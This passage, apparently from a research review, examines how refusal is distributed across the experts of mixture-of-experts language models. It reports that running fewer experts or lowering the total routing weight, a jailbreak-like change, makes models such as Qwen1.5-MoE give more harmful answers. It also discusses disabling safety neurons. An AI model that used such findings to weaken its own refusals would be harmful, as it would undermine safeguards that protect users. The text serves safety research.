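How a model handles its routing weights predicts whether it became less safe, but whether it has shared experts doesn't. Some models rescale the selected experts' weights to a fixed total, usually 1, while others leave them unchanged. Suppose a token's two experts have weights of 0.64 and 0.24, and the server runs only the one with the higher weight. Without rescaling, the total weight drops from 0.88 to 0.64, so the routed experts contribute less to the layer's output. With rescaling, the remaining expert gets a weight of 1, so the total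 stays the same.

Two more models without rescaling became less safe, but only when they ran even fewer experts. Among the models with rescaling, only Qwen3 became significantly less safe under this jailbreak at any setting. It did so when running 2 experts instead of 8, which also ruined its accuracy.

Potraghloo and colleagues tested this explanation within the three affected models, which provides stronger evidence than comparing architectures. Reducing the total weight without removing experts made all three models produce more harmful answers. Removing experts while restoring the total weight had this effect only in Qwen1.5-MoE. Some of the apparent dependence on particular experts may therefore be dependence on the routed experts' total contribution.

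This adds another confound to the comparison of *SAFEx*'s four models. Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeekMoE 16B don't rescale their routing weights, while Qwen3 does. Disabling an expert can therefore change the total routed weight in the first two models but not in Qwen3.

The speed-up removes each token's lowest-ranked experts, which differ from token to token, so these results don't measure concentration in a fixed group. They do indicate that the experts matter for refusal early in the answer. In Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 of the 101 answers that became harmful differed from the original answer at the first token. A study that disabled experts only later in the answer might miss most of the effect.

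### Balancing scope

The argument about balancing scope is that a wide scope in pretraining lets experts specialize, specialization sends harmful requests to a few experts, and safety training then changes those experts most. Controlled experiments support the first step, at least for subjects such as code and math.

The step from subjects to harm is the weakest. Harmful requests cover many subjects, so specialization by subject could spread refusal across more experts. Suppose requests about nerve agents go to chemistry experts and requests about fraud go to finance experts. Safety training would change both groups, so refusal would involve many experts when measured over all harmful requests, even though refusal of chemistry requests alone could be highly concentrated. The studies that disabled experts combined many kinds of request, so they could have missed this pattern.

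The last step is uncertain too, because safety training can teach a model to send harmful requests to different experts. Liang and colleagues found that full fine-tuning worked largely this way. The balancing loss may also reduce concentration during safety training, though no experiment has tested this on safety data.

### Capacity limits

A tight capacity limit should make safety training less concentrated, because a full expert can't learn from the tokens it drops. The size of this effect is unknown, because nobody has measured whether dropping safety examples changes which experts learn to refuse.

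Capacity limits are also an unlikely explanation for differences between recent models, since dropless training now appears to be the usual choice.

### Shared experts

Shared experts process every request, so they could learn much of the refusal that routed experts would otherwise learn. They learn safety readily when developers train them directly. Meng and colleagues trained either the shared experts or three routed experts of Qwen1.5-MoE and measured how strongly each version preferred safer answers to less safe ones, relative to the original model. This margin reached 5.3 with the shared experts and 3.3 with the routed ones.

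That doesn't show where ordinary safety training, which can change any part of the model, puts refusal. Meng and colleagues say safety is concentrated in the shared experts of Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeekMoE 16B. But disabling the safety-relevant neurons in those experts raised compliance with harmful requests by less than 5 points in the original versions of both models.

The effect of shared experts on the routed experts is even less certain, because researchers disagree about whether shared experts help routed experts specialize. In the comparisons between released models, having shared experts did not predict how many refusals a model lost or the harm from running fewer experts.

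### Expert size

Smaller experts could let refusal occupy a smaller part of the model, in which case a safety method that retrains selected experts might need to retrain a smaller share of them. Liang and colleagues varied the number of experts they retrained in OLMoE, which has 64 per layer, and in Qwen3, which has 128. In both models, retraining about 10–15% of the experts in each layer gave the best balance of safety and general ability, so Qwen3 needed more experts retrained but not a smaller share.

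This is only indirect evidence against the prediction, because it concerns which experts are useful to retrain, not which ones the original model relied on. The main evidence for the prediction is that Siddiky and colleagues found Mixtral's refusals hard to remove, but Mixtral is also the model whose result has the most obvious alternative explanation. The claim that smaller experts lead to more concentrated refusal is therefore the least supported part of the argument. No study has varied expert size alone and measured the effect on refusal.

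Part of any model's safety may also be independent of all four choices. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* found that some of the refusal signal bypasses the experts, so two models with very different routers could still share much of their refusal mechanism.

### A test that researchers could run now

Pretraining a large set of matched models is expensive, but one suitable pair already exists. Wang, Bhagia and Min released EMO and an ordinary MoE model with the same architecture and training data. Each has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens. The main difference is that EMO's training restricted each document to a pool of experts.

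EMO loses much less accuracy than the ordinary model when only the experts most relevant to a subject are kept, so the two clearly specialize differently. Researchers could give both models identical safety training, compare how much each expert's weights changed, and then disable experts to see which ones refusal depends on. They should test each kind of harmful request separately, since refusals about medicine and fraud might depend on different pools of experts in EMO. If refusal were no more concentrated in EMO than in the ordinary model, even within a single subject, it would be hard to argue that specialization determines which experts safety training affects.

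Comparing these two models can't show the effects of balancing scope, shared experts or expert size, which are the same in both. Li has proposed experiments that would vary all three under an equal training budget. The planned measurements include prediction loss, load balance and the link between subject and routing, but not safety. The experiments could also test whether these choices affect how concentrated safety is if every model received the same safety training and then the same refusal tests.
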